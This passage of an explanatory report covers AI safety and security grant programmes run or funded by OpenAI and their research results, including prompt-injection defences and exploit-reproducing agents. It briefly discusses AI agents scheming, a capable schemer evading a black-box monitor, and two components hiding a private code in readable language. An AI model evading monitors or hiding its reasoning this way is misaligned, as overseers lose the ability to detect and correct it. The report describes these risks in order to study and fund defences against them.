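OpenAI's share of the credit for StruQ is also modest, because the paper lists nine funders and doesn't specify what each paid for. Neither StruQ nor PromptShield names the Cybersecurity Grant Program. Berkeley also received $950,000 for superalignment research in 2024, so the money could have come from that funding. The cybersecurity grant is much more likely, since OpenAI publicly named Wagner's lab as a recipient and described this subject.

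### Finding vulnerabilities at Boston University

The Boston University grant is harder to connect to any particular paper. It aimed to make language models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code, where they still had much room to improve in 2023.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), a study from the same university, tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on code with and without security flaws. Most of the models often classified code as vulnerable even after programmers had fixed it. Small changes to the code, such as added blank spaces, sometimes reversed a model's answer. When the researchers added a harmless use of a C function with a reputation for being unsafe, GPT-4 classified safe code as vulnerable. Across tests of this kind, GPT-4 answered wrongly in 17% of cases.

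There is no confirmed link between this study and OpenAI's funding. It is more useful as a record of where the field stood when OpenAI was choosing its first projects, and its results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a later paper from the university's security lab, gives a very different picture. It describes CVE-GENIE, a group of AI agents that work from the public catalogue of known software flaws. For each flaw, the agents try to rebuild the affected software, trigger the flaw and check that they have triggered it. Defenders can use the results to test whether their tools detect the flaw or whether a patch fixes it. The researchers used only flaws that already had a public patch.

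CVE-GENIE used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reproduce 428 of 841 flaws (about 51%), at an average cost of $2.77 each. In 231 of the 428 cases, nobody had published a working demonstration for the agents to copy. CVE-GENIE did best on software libraries and much worse on desktop programs, partly because the agents could only type commands, not click through a graphical interface.

The system depended on dividing the work among several agents. A single agent doing everything reproduced none of a set of 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce every time. Without the agents that criticise the others' work, the system reproduced only 8 and had many more false successes.

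The researchers thank four OpenAI employees for discussions and guidance but don't mention funding from OpenAI, so the paper doesn't count as a result of the grant, though the grant may well have led to the contact. OpenAI had said it wanted more dialogue with security researchers, and here that evidently happened. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI gave its Superalignment grantees the contact it had promised them.

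### The changes of March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI announced five priorities for new applications:

- finding and patching vulnerabilities in software;
- preventing models from exposing private training data;
- detecting and responding to skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time;
- making AI work more accurately and reliably with existing security tools;
- protecting AI agents against sophisticated attacks.

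This is probably better seen as an overdue update than as the wider range of projects OpenAI described. Nearly all of the 16 ideas from 2023 were about using AI to protect ordinary computers. The priorities on training data and agents are about protecting AI systems themselves, which OpenAI had been funding for some time. Breuer's lab at Dartmouth was studying how to protect training data, and Wagner's work on prompt injection is directly relevant to agents, which constantly read text written by strangers.

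OpenAI also introduced "microgrants", small awards of API credits for researchers who want to test an idea quickly, but it didn't say how large they would be.

Credits would have suited the Boston University work well. At $2.77 per flaw, CVE-GENIE's attempt at all 841 would have cost about $2,300, so a single $10,000 award in credits could have paid for it four times over. Credits could have paid for StruQ's final comparisons with GPT-4, but not for its main experiment, which involved retraining open models from an early stage and required the researchers to have their own computing power. StruQ urges companies to let outsiders train base models because its method depends on that access.

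In 2024, OpenAI described eight projects, some in reasonable detail. In 2025 it reported less about its existing grantees, writing only that the 28 projects had given it "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defence, without explaining what it had learned.

### From research grants to credits for security teams

The largest change came on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through the programme. That is ten times the original fund, although earlier grants could also be in cash.

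OpenAI pledged the credits when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which it considered its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the credits were for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That requirement ruled out most newcomers, whereas in 2023 a student with a promising idea could apply on much the same terms as a security company.

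In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives vetted users more freedom to do security work with its models. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and the two are hard to tell apart. OpenAI's safeguards had therefore hindered legitimate work, and the company hoped that checking users' identities would reduce the problem.

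For some defenders, this access was probably worth more than the credits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was not immediately opening full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because that would have let people automate its use at scale. Recipients of API credits may therefore have had to wait to spend them freely on the new model. By April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and releasing a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

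OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first four recipients of the credits. Socket and Semgrep work on securing software components that other programs depend on, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine OpenAI's models with human experts who look for vulnerabilities. All four are security companies, whereas most of the recipients OpenAI named in 2024 were university groups. The post also lists large firms such as Bank of America, Cisco and NVIDIA as supporters of the wider access effort, not as recipients of credits. OpenAI did not say how much the four companies received or how much of the $10 million it had awarded.

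OpenAI seems to have meant the change of direction to last. In a note dated 5 February 2026, reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, OpenAI wrote that the programme would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models" for cyber defence. In another 2026 post, OpenAI said it was "launching a $10M Cybersecurity Grant Program", as if the previous three years had been a separate programme.

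OpenAI has not announced an end to cash grants for research, so it may still make some. But all the new support it announced in 2026 is in credits, and it named no new research project under the programme that year. Credits are defensible if the aim is to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible, since companies like Trail of Bits can use a capable model immediately, and the models of 2026 are far better at this work than those of 2023. They are less useful for research on the weaknesses of the models themselves. A lab that wanted to repeat the StruQ experiments would need someone else to pay for the training, and it might not qualify for the credits either without a record of fixing vulnerabilities in other people's software.

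## Grants on public input, agents and moral judgement

OpenAI also offered grants on three narrower subjects. Ten teams received $100,000 each to test ways for the public to shape how AI models behave. Researchers could apply for grants of up to $100,000 to study AI agents, and Duke University won about $1 million for work on predicting people's moral judgements. The names of the public-input teams and the results of their projects are publicly available, which isn't true of the Fast Grants.

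### Democratic Inputs to AI

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023), OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants for experiments in using a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then reaches a decision transparently. Its sample questions included when an assistant should give medical advice and who an image generator should depict when asked for "a CEO". OpenAI cared more about the methods than the answers, and wrote that the results were "not (at least for now)" meant to be binding.

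The terms were stricter than those of the Cybersecurity Grant Program. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten, or about 1%, a lower acceptance rate than for the Fast Grants. OpenAI described all ten projects and shared the teams' code.

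| Project | Approach |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts discuss particular cases, and the team records what they considered |
| Collective Dialogues | Participants, experts and AI develop policies meant to win support across political groups |
| Deliberation at Scale | Participants deliberate on AI policy |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot interviews people about their values |
| Energize.AI | Looks for proposals with support across polarised groups |
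| Generative Social Choice | Uses mathematical theory to pick a few positions that represent the range of opinion |
| Inclusive.AI | People spread voting tokens over several statements to show how strongly they feel |
| Rappler | The Philippine news organisation runs focus groups online and in person |
| Recursive Public | Looks for proposals with support across polarised groups |
| Ubuntu-AI | Pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their designs |

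OpenAI reported that many teams found opinions changed often, even from day to day, so it is unclear how long the result of any one consultation stays valid. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists also liked the models' behaviour more. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Rappler's team struggled even with the people it did reach, because speech recognition tools worked badly in Tagalog and other Philippine languages.

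The teams also disagreed in practice about what a good collective decision looks like. Collective Dialogues looked for policies that opposing groups could all support, and every guideline it produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, including one on vaccine information. The process was designed to find such guidelines, so this support is less surprising than it sounds. The risk is that the statements everybody accepts will be vague. One clause in the same project, which had 85% support, called for the chosen policy to be updated regularly as new issues arise. Few people would oppose that, and it gives a developer very little guidance on what a model should do.

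### Eliciting values at the Meaning Alignment Institute

The team behind Democratic Fine-Tuning, from a research organisation called the Meaning Alignment Institute, tried to avoid this vagueness. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the method, which they call Moral Graph Elicitation, and a trial of it with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took the median participant 15 minutes:

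1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves, or about somebody they admire, and what that person paid attention to.
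3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser.
5. Where a majority agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, valid only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows together are the moral graph.

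Value A is "wiser" than value B for a person, in the sense used here, if they no longer need B once they have learned to choose by A. This could be because A clarifies what really mattered about B or balances B against something else that matters.

The cards make agreement easier because they describe things to look for instead of positions. On the abortion question, a rule might be to follow the word of a religious leader. One participant's card instead suggested helping the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life. Another suggested encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and a single answer could follow both cards.

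To find the best values in the graph, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that also score highly. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A simple count would give A and D one vote each. PageRank also passes some of A's support on to D, so with its usual settings D would get about 47% of the total score, A 34% and B 18%.

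The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before. Of the participants, 97% produced a card and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. After seeing where their card had ended up, 89% thought the position was fair. Participants agreed, for instance, that it is wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bullet list of different viewpoints.

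The researchers hoped the method would also recognise expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations on the abortion question in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

#### How strong the agreement is

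The participants agreed on how a chatbot should talk to a girl considering an abortion, which is a much easier question than whether abortion is wrong. Two people can both want her to speak to someone with more experience but disagree entirely about who that should be.

Each arrow in the graph also rests on fewer judgements than "500 Americans" suggests. The participants judged three stories each, making about 1,500 judgements in total. That averages fewer than 15 per arrow, since some of the judgements were about stories that didn't win a majority.

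A more serious problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees may endorse the value or may just find the story convincing. One test would be to write stories for the same pair of values in both directions. If participants accepted both, their answers would be weak evidence about the values. Klingefjord and colleagues list this problem among their limitations and write that more work is needed to determine how easily a story can sway people.

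They also tested whether cards written for one question would apply to another. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but they had already selected the cards for popularity or newness and for similarity to each participant's own value. The result could also mean many cards are general enough to fit almost any conversation, which would weaken the claim that the cards give precise guidance.

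A different objection is that PageRank is designed to give some judgements more influence than others, while participants in another grantee's study, Inclusive.AI, saw voting methods as fairer and more democratic when everyone had an equal say. People may not mind this much in practice, given the 89% who accepted their card's position. Klingefjord and colleagues also compared their method with two consultations on pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question about legitimacy.

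The project was not fully independent of its funder. Ryan Lowe, one of the three authors, did most of his work on it while he was a researcher at OpenAI, and OpenAI thanked him in its posts about the programme. Enthusiasm from OpenAI staff therefore shouldn't count as an outside endorsement of the method, though this connection is no reason to distrust the numbers.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published, so they couldn't tell whether people would prefer such a model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later said the method filters out ideological slogans and reveals the criteria beneath them, but still described building such theories into AI systems and institutions as the main challenge.

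### What OpenAI did with the results

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system to collect public input and encode it into OpenAI's models, and would run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. It was at work by April, when team member Teddy Lee discussed it in a talk that OpenAI published as *Collective Alignment* (2024).

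The work continued after May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Tyna Eloundou, who wrote the January 2024 post with Lee, was one of the four core contributors.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

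The 80% agreement is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI refers to the participants' judgements as pairwise preferences, so the figure probably counts pairs of answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and someone ranking them at random would agree with the model on three pairs on average. At 80%, they would agree on just under five. OpenAI also warns that GPT-5 Thinking had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. It might have agreed with people quite often without reading the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the agreement was due to the Spec.

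OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could do this for a much larger survey.

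OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It wrote that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. This is the clearest link between the public-input work and OpenAI's rules, and it goes further than the 2023 programme promised, since that programme's results were not meant to bind the company.

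However, the survey falls well short of the democratic process OpenAI defined in 2023. The participants did not deliberate with one another or decide anything, and OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood them. Participants also had to be able to read English, although the 2023 teams had found that language was one of the main barriers to participation.

OpenAI's survey method also differs greatly from the Meaning Alignment Institute's. Klingefjord and colleagues argued that preferences are a poor guide to what people care about, because they depend on people's current understanding of the options. OpenAI collected preferences, then acknowledged that it needed deeper methods with more context and more time for deliberation, like several it had funded two years earlier. Its description of the survey does not mention the grantees' prototypes, so the promised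 pilots may have taken place elsewhere or not at all. The programme's influence on the Spec was probably indirect, through the team it led OpenAI to create.

### Grants for research on agents

OpenAI opened a round of grants for research on AI agents on 14 December 2023, the day it announced the Fast Grants. *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) offered between $10,000 and $100,000 per project, possibly with API credits or ChatGPT subscriptions, for projects lasting three to eight months. Anyone could apply until 20 January 2024, but OpenAI particularly wanted applications from academics, nonprofits and independent researchers, and would not fund commercial products.

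Most of the research questions were practical:

- How can a developer tell whether an agent is reliable enough for a particular job?
- Which actions should need a person's approval, and how can that person get enough context to judge them?
- What should an agent do by default when its user hasn't given an instruction?
- Does the reasoning an agent displays match how it actually reached its decision?
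- How can other systems monitor an agent automatically, and when do they still need a human?
- How can people verify an agent's identity, or trace an action back to whoever is responsible for it?
- How can someone interrupt an agent safely?

The last of these is harder than it sounds. If a user stops an agent halfway through moving a company's files to a new server, some files may be in both places and others in neither. A safe agent needs both an off switch and a way to finish or undo what it has started.

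OpenAI wanted answers that developers could use soon, for instance within twelve months. It also invited work on indirect effects, such as lost jobs, people relying too heavily on agents, and many agents failing at once for the same reason.

Much less is public about the programme's awards and results than about those of Democratic Inputs. OpenAI said it would notify successful applicants by 9 February 2024, but the programme's page, now marked closed, doesn't give the recipients, the number of awards or the total budget. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists no grant for research on agents, so the company probably paid for any awards itself. If projects began soon after selection, even the longest would have ended by about October 2024. Their results may well have been published, but readers would have to identify them from the acknowledgements.

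### Predicting moral judgements at Duke

The Duke award predates the other programmes. Duke University's *Making Moral AI* lists it as a research grant from OpenAI LP, part of OpenAI's for-profit side, running from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026. eWeek reports that it was worth $1 million and funded work in Duke's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab under Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, with Jana Schaich Borg as co-investigator.

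heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* describes a three-year award from OpenAI's nonprofit, ending in 2025. The nonprofit paid Duke $333,333 in 2023, a third of $1 million, so the $1 million total and the three instalments are probably right. Duke's own record shows a fourth year, possibly because universities often get extra time to spend a grant.

The aim was to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgements. Much of the research in this area concerns who should get a donated kidney when several patients need one. A simple approach is to show someone many pairs of patients, ask which of the two should get the kidney, and estimate how much weight the person gives to each difference between them. The usual formula is

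probability of choosing patient A = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

where each d is a difference between the patients, each w is the weight the person gives it, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B but has waited five years less. If the person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.3 for each year of waiting, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model predicts a 38% chance that they choose A.

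This only works if people's answers are reasonably stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by asking participants to choose between two patients, and found instability in their moral preferences. The paper warns that an AI tool built on such answers could make decisions that conflict with the values of the people it is supposed to represent. Instability also limits how accurate any prediction can be. If someone would favour patient A on four days out of five, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong about a fifth of the time. The Democratic Inputs teams also found that opinions changed from day to day.

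Instability is a particular problem for active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. This saves time, but one uncharacteristic answer early on can lead the program to choose the wrong questions. Both Duke investigators coauthored, with three others, a paper on the pros and cons of active learning for moral preferences. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which is based on qualitative research into kidney allocation, cites that paper.

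All three papers closely match the grant's subject, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's money funded them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg have also written a book with Vincent Conitzer, another coauthor of the active-learning paper, on how AI could help people make better moral decisions. According to heise online, Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he was not allowed to talk about the OpenAI project.

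## Money given to funds that others run: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

OpenAI's own staff chose the recipients of the Fast Grants, but the company has also paid into two pooled funds that others run. In October 2023 it helped set up the AI Safety Fund with three rival developers and a group of philanthropists. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute runs.

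Donors to a pooled fund don't choose which applications it funds, at least formally. This matters most when the research could embarrass one of them. A biologist who suspects that OpenAI's models could help people make weapons may not want to ask OpenAI to fund a study of the risk, and readers have more reason to trust a reassuring result if OpenAI didn't choose the researchers.

However, a donor can keep much of its influence without reading applications. It can join only funds whose subjects suit it, earmark its money for particular projects, have its people help set the research agenda, or stop giving. Pooling also makes the money harder to trace, because researchers usually thank the fund in their papers. A search for OpenAI's name in acknowledgements will therefore miss most of this work.

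### The AI Safety Fund

OpenAI's partners in the AI Safety Fund were Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The four companies had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, earlier in 2023. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and their philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to the fund. The philanthropic partners were the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype.

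The AI Safety Fund was mainly for testing models, which is a narrower aim than alignment research. It would pay for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, especially for potentially dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies had promised the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems, and the Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

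The Forum's announcements don't break down the $10 million by donor. The best evidence of OpenAI's share is its nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which lists $1 million to Meridian Prime, the fund's administrator at the time. OpenAI therefore gave at least $1 million, somewhat under 10% of the total, and more if the company also contributed or the nonprofit paid more in a later year. If each of the four developers gave $1 million, the philanthropists provided most of the money for what the Forum presents as a joint initiative with the industry.

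#### The first grants

The fund began awarding grants in April 2024, without an open competition for this first round. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the administrator wrote that the money would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers it had approached, for work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks. It promised to name them on the fund's website that July and to post their results there too.

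The fund would pay only for research on model versions that developers had already deployed. This rule keeps the research relevant to what the public uses, and it means developers don't have to give outsiders early access. But it also means that grantees will usually discover a dangerous capability after release, when many people can already use it.

#### The open calls

In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund invited anyone eligible to apply. Its call for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The fund initially aimed to support 8 to 10 projects in cybersecurity and biosecurity combined. It also asked for proposals on evaluating AI agents and on synthetic content (text, images or video made by AI).

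The smallest of these awards would be $350,000, while OpenAI's own Cybersecurity Grant Program offered money in increments of $10,000. For that program, OpenAI would not consider offensive projects and preferred practical tools for defenders. The AI Safety Fund asked for tests of how well models attack, such as whether they can exploit new vulnerabilities or automate a long chain of steps in an attack.

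The fund also wanted "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without help from AI. The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 30% of novices with a chatbot complete a hacking exercise, compared with 22% with only a search engine and 5% with no help. The chatbot adds 25 percentage points over no help, but only 8 over the search engine, which most attackers would otherwise use. The fund therefore asked for robust comparison groups, such as people with internet access or expert coaching, and for participants with representative backgrounds and skills.

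#### The second cohort

The fund received more than 100 proposals and gave 11 of them a total of more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It accepted just under 11% of proposals, compared with 1.9% for the Fast Grants, and gave each project a little over $450,000 on average.

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | "Black box" monitors that detect scheming by AI agents |
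| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | Comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools |
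| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", presumably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents |

None of the 11 titles is clearly about synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on it. Most of the projects measure risks, but Apollo's aims to build a safeguard, a black-box monitor for scheming. An agent is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. A black-box monitor checks what the agent writes and does for signs of this, without access to the model's internal computations. A company that rents a model from OpenAI could therefore use one, though it could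 not use most interpretability methods. But a sufficiently capable schemer could behave well in everything the monitor can see.

The cybersecurity projects could last up to a year, so any that started around the announcement in December 2025 could run until December 2026. Applicants had to plan for feedback from other researchers and to favour open-source licences unless openness would be dangerous. Some results may therefore have to stay private. For example, researchers should probably not publish the details of an evaluation that shows exactly how to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

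### How the developers' own Forum came to run the fund

An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian is a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997 that had mostly worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. Its advisory committee for the fund included independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and "experts from AI companies", so the developers could have had some voice from the beginning, though Meridian held the money.

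The Meridian Institute (2025) announced in a statement dated 12 May 2025 that it would wind down by the end of September because it had less work lined up and funding for American nonprofits was hard to find. It planned to lay off most of its staff and transfer projects to other organisations where it could. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over managing the fund.

So the developers don't appear to have pushed Meridian out, but its collapse doesn't explain why the fund went to the Forum instead of another independent grantmaker. An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, hosted on an unrelated domain, includes a notice with one explanation. If the copy is accurate, the fund said the Forum would bring "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to emerging safety priorities.

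The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body. Its *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from its member organisations, whose fees pay for its work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So a fund that pays outsiders to look for dangerous capabilities in leading AI models is managed by a body that the makers of many of those models oversee.

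In its November 2024 call, the fund told applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. It may still consider proposals from critics, but its claim to independence is hard to defend now that four of its original funders belong to the Forum, which runs it. OpenAI probably has less control over this fund than it had over the Fast Grants, since it shares the Forum with five competitors. But those competitors have many of the same interests, and all six would probably prefer research that makes their models safer to research that makes the whole industry look reckless.

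#### Who chose the second cohort

It isn't clear who selected the second cohort, so we can't use it to judge how much the change of management mattered. Cybersecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025, nearly four months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have finished or nearly finished the selection by then. The Forum published the list on 11 December, almost eleven months after the deadline, and wrote only that the projects had gone through "a rigorous review process".

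The list itself doesn't suggest that anyone steered the money away from awkward subjects. It includes work on scheming, biological weapons and hacking, all risks that would reflect badly on a developer whose model posed them. No project is obviously about the companies' own conduct, such as whether they keep their safety commitments. The fund's calls were for technical research, so that gap probably comes from its original remit and not from the Forum.

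The delay hurt applicants in any case. OpenAI aimed to answer Fast Grants applicants within four weeks, but a researcher who applied to the AI Safety Fund in January 2025 may have waited most of the year. A project designed to test the models of late 2024 would need substantial changes by the end of 2025. The fund depended on its administrator as well as its donors, and the administrator failed.

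According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the rest of the money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. The Forum now decides which bottlenecks are urgent, so these grants will be a better test of its independence. The fund started with a little over $10 million and gave more than $5 million to the second cohort, so after the first cohort and administrative costs there is probably much less than $5 million left. As a US nonprofit, the Forum has to file a Form 990, which should eventually show how much it paid each American grantee.

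### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project's early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today.

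OpenAI's contribution, worth about £5.6 million, was nearly half of the £12 million that the institute added to the fund that month and about 21% of the fund's new total of £27 million. It was three quarters the size of the whole Fast Grants programme, and OpenAI may have paid for only half of that programme.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's contribution would let the institute fund more projects in the current round, all of which had already passed its review. The institute funded 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each, so OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of them, the ones most likely to have gone unfunded without it. The number that depended on OpenAI's money could be lower if another donor would have stepped in, or higher if the last projects funded were smaller than average.

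OpenAI did not say whether the company or its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was paying. If the foundation paid in 2026, the payment should appear in its tax return for that year, which will probably not be public until late 2027. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, is helping to administer the grant.

#### From 800 applications to 60

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of the applications. Government Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* that the winners came from eight countries.

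The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a process in two stages:

1. Applicants sent a short "expression of interest" by 10 September 2025. The institute scored it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and whether the team could deliver.
2. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" for about four weeks to improve the plan and budget. They then submitted a full application by 15 October. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications, and applicants were to hear the outcome between 5 and 19 November.

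About 700 applicants therefore never had to write a full proposal, and the 101 who did had a 59% chance of winning.

The weak point is the speed of the first stage. The institute planned to tell applicants whether they had made the shortlist by 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that date and started after the deadline, it had to assess about 160 applications per working day, more than the roughly 135 that OpenAI would have needed to assess for the Fast Grants. Reviewers could have started on early applications before the deadline, but many people apply on the last day. In the second stage, the panel had three to five weeks for 101 proposals, so it had to assess only four to seven per working day.

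#### Stricter terms than the Fast Grants

OpenAI had expected to treat Fast Grants to universities as gifts, with a brief email every quarter. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out much tighter conditions. The institute normally pays a month in arrears, and only after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. Recipients must also send a final report. If they can't complete the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

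These conditions should make it easier for the funders to tell whether a project has failed. They also make the programme harder for the newcomers OpenAI had tried to attract in 2023. A small nonprofit has to pay its staff for a month before the institute reimburses it, although the institute could pay some of the money in advance in exceptional cases. Doctoral students could lead an application only if their institution employed them, and applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to be approved.

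Recipients keep the intellectual property in their results, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. Whether they need permission to publish depends on the project and the source of the money. The institute advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results, a weaker commitment to publication than OpenAI made in the Fast Grants. Other funders could set their own terms, so projects funded with OpenAI's money may have different rules from those the institute funds directly.

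### What the Alignment Project funded

In its announcement, OpenAI argued that AI developers are suited to alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are well placed to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas. It particularly wanted research that would still matter if today's methods stop working as AI advances. In 2023, by contrast, it had been most excited to fund outsiders who would build on its own weak-to-strong experiments.

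Funding theory makes sense, since a company under commercial pressure has little reason to pay its own staff to work on ideas that may take ten years. But theorists are unlikely to find fault with a particular OpenAI product, and they cannot do much of the outside checking that OpenAI called for in July 2023. The AI Safety Fund's evaluations are closer to that aim, though they are limited to models already in use.

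#### A model that proposes and a model that checks

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. One part of the project tracks where web text came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model learns from a confident forum post much as it learns from a textbook. If the training data also records the source, a model can learn that somebody made a claim without treating the claim as true. LawZero hopes this will also stop the system from picking up bad habits from the people who wrote its training data.

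The other part splits the system into one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own, because such goals could give it a reason to deceive people.

This helps only if the written exchange contains the reasoning that determined the answer. OpenAI listed the same problem, the faithfulness of chains of thought, among its topics for the Fast Grants. Two components trained together might also learn to use innocent phrases as a private code, which would make the exchange readable but misleading.

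#### Rules, incentives and forgetting

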